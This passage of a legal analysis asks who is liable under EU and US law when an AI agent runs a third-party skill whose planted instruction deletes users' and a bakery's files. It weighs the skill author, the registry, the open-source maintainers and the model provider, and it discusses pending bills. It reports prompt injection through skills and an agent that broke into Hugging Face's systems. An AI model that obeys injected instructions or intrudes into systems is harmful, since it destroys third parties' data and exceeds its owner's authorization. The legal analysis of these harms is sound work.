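A company that builds the free agent into something it sells is a manufacturer. If a firm sold small computers with OpenClaw already installed, it would be liable for a defect in OpenClaw, even though the volunteers who wrote the code would not.

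That firm would also have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement to ship products with a secure default configuration. The Act takes effect in stages, according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*, Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) and OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| June 11, 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
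| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, including in products already on the market |
| December 11, 2027 | The remaining duties, including secure defaults |

The secure-default duty doesn't mention sandboxes, so regulators and courts will have to decide whether an agent that runs strangers' skills without one is secure by default. Their decision could also affect compensation, because under the directive a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, though the firm could still try to prove otherwise.

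The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards," organizations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation may be one. Stewards' main duty, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), is to document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. According to OpenSSF, they must also report vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities. Stewards don't have to meet the secure-default duty, and Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline* notes that the Act's fines don't apply to them.

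It is still hard to tell who is a steward. According to *최신 동향*, a Korean guide to the law, about a quarter of the Commission's 75-page draft guidance on the Act, published in March 2026, dealt with that definition. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* describes an amendment, in force since August, that coordinates the Act with the cybersecurity rules in the EU's AI Act. The amendment did not create a new claim for people in the bakery's position.

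### The skill's author

If the author planted the instruction on purpose, the bakery has a strong moral case but often can't identify the author to sue. ClawHub did not verify publishers' identities when the ClawHavoc campaign began, and a thief is unlikely to have used a real name.

A careless author may be easier to find but harder to hold liable, because someone who shares a skill for free and not as part of a business probably falls under the exception for noncommercial software.

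It is also unclear whether a written skill is a product. The Product Liability Directive covers software but not information, such as the contents of an e-book. BCLP, a law firm, quotes the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code." A skill without scripts could be compared to a cookbook, which is information, or to a program, because an agent may carry out within seconds an absurd instruction that a cook could notice. A court will have to decide which comparison fits better.

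### The registry

Under the directive, an injured person who can't identify a liable business in the EU can ask the product's distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable.

This rule can extend to an online platform only if the platform lets consumers make purchases or other contracts with traders at a distance, and if further conditions are met. ClawHub doesn't fit that description well when it distributes hobbyists' free skills. A registry that sold skills on behalf of professional developers would come much closer.

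ClawHub could also be liable for its audit labels. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, but not for what the websites publish in their own name. ClawHub itself puts the word "Pass" beside a skill. The bakery would still have to show that ClawHub was careless in applying the label and that the label caused its loss, which would be difficult because the bakery never saw it. The hobbyist, who may have relied on the label, would have a better argument.

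### The model provider

The model provider is the only party in the example that clearly runs a business, and it probably has the most money. But a private client such as the couple would have to prove that the model was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect.

Claimants could argue that the provider knew customers would connect its model to agents with access to files. Under the directive, courts must consider foreseeable use and the effect of other products that people can be expected to connect. The provider would reply that its model followed instructions from software the owner had chosen, and that the owner could have limited what the agent was able to delete.

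A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defense. The defense looks weak for prompt injection, which developers have known about for years. But the provider could also argue that no one is entitled to expect a model that always resists prompt injection, because nobody knows how to prevent it completely.

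Other rules favor the couple:

- If the model was defective, the provider can't reduce what it owes them because the skill's author also contributed to the damage.
- The provider's terms of service can't exclude its liability to them.
- They can ask the court to make the provider disclose relevant evidence if their claim is plausible.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or its causal link to the damage once they show that it is likely.

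The hobbyist would have a weaker claim for their own deleted photos. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, and the hobbyist, unlike the couple, ran a stranger's skill with no sandbox or backup, which could count as fault.

*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 German ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly, and it treated the summaries as Google's own statements. That reasoning applies less clearly to an agent, because Google wrote and published its summaries, while an agent acts on its owner's instructions with its owner's accounts. But the ruling suggests that a general warning about AI mistakes may not protect a provider.

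### How an American claim would differ

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's product directive, so the bakery would rely mostly on state law. To win a negligence claim, it would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. A claim against the hobbyist is again the simplest.

Claims against OpenClaw's maintainers or the model provider may also fail because American courts often refuse to make a careless stranger pay for purely financial losses, such as a week of missed orders. The bakery would have a stronger claim if it could persuade the court that deleting its files damaged its property.

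Disclaimers matter less to the bakery than to the hobbyist, because only the hobbyist agreed to them. Free software usually comes "as is," with a license that rejects responsibility for damage, and commercial providers limit their liability in their terms. If the bakery sues a provider, however, the provider's terms may require the hobbyist to cover the provider's losses.

The main federal law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly concerns intentional conduct. It covers someone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and intentionally causes damage without authorization. That wording seems broad enough to include a malicious skill written in plain English, which may not count as software under EU law. But a hobbyist who only wanted an agent to tidy folders lacked the necessary intent. The act also doesn't allow suits over negligent software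 design, so it offers little against the maintainers or the model provider.

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent that logged in to customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026, a US federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers'. Perplexity appealed. The case involved the agent's maker, not its users, but it suggests that an owner can't always authorize an agent to enter someone else's system.

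Some lawyers want courts to stop asking whether anyone was careless when the most capable systems cause harm. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, written after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, Porcaro (2026) points to the existing rule for ultrahazardous activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous even when people take care. Under that rule, whoever carries out the activity pays for the harm even if they were careful. The rule fits a powerful model that attacks other companies better than it fits a home agent that sorts folders, because courts have usually kept it for uncommon activities.

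### The SAFE AI Act and other proposals

On December 2, 2026, three members of Congress released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

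The bakery looks like the kind of third party the draft is meant to cover, but the model in the example followed the instructions in a skill. The bakery might have a claim if "unintended" means that the developer didn't intend the action, but if it means that the model departed from its instructions, the provider could argue that it didn't. The bill also focuses on frontier AI, the most advanced models, so a hobbyist who used a small one might fall outside it. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which announced the bill's outline in November, stressed safety rules and civil penalties and didn't mention liability to victims.

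Other proposals would divide responsibility differently. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm from their agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, would void terms that waive the rights of an AI product's users. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it could also make a business or person that deploys an AI system liable in place of a developer who is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. If that included hobbyists, the owner in the example could have to pay for the developer's mistake.

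### Would liability lead to safer defaults?

Supporters of liability argue that companies will build safer products if they have to pay for the damage those products cause. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, makes this case for a model bill that would treat a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its AI model. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties used the same argument to support civil and criminal liability for users as well as makers.

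The argument is strongest when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that turning on a sandbox costs an agent's maker $10 per user each year in support and lost convenience. It reduces each user's yearly chance of harming a third party through the agent from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000, and the average loss is $5,000. The sandbox prevents $20 of expected harm per user each year for $10. A maker with no liability saves money by leaving it off, but full liability would make turning it on the less expensive choice.

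But if only a quarter of victims discover what happened and claim successfully, the sandbox saves the maker just $5 in compensation, so leaving it off is again cheaper. This is a realistic worry with agents, as in the case of the canceled gym reservation. Rules on logs and disclosure of evidence may therefore matter as much as the rule on who pays.

Open-source developers raise a different objection, that they work without pay and one large claim could ruin them. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act* reports critics' fear that the original draft of the Act would deter people from releasing their work. Lawmakers then softened the draft with exceptions, and ITPro's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act* called the agreed text a reprieve. The exceptions answer much of the objection in Europe, but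 they also leave OpenClaw's volunteers with no legal reason to turn on the sandbox.

Liability could also favor large companies. If testing and insurance cost $500,000 a year, a company with 10 million users pays 5 cents per user, and one with 10,000 users pays $50. The EU directive gives small software makers some relief by letting larger manufacturers that use their components agree in advance not to reclaim compensation from them. An injured person can still sue the small maker directly.

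Rules for open models could be harsher. Under another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a developer that releases an AI model for anyone to download would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for the next five years, including harm from versions other people had modified. The bill exempts end users, so hobbyists would not have to pay, but they might have fewer models to run at home. Once a company has published a model, it cannot watch for misuse or cut off a user, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

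Stricter liability also does little about anonymous authors unless someone else is liable for their work. Making registries liable would give them a reason to check identities, but it would also exclude some hobbyists who prefer not to give their names. The EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims who still have nobody to sue, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to.
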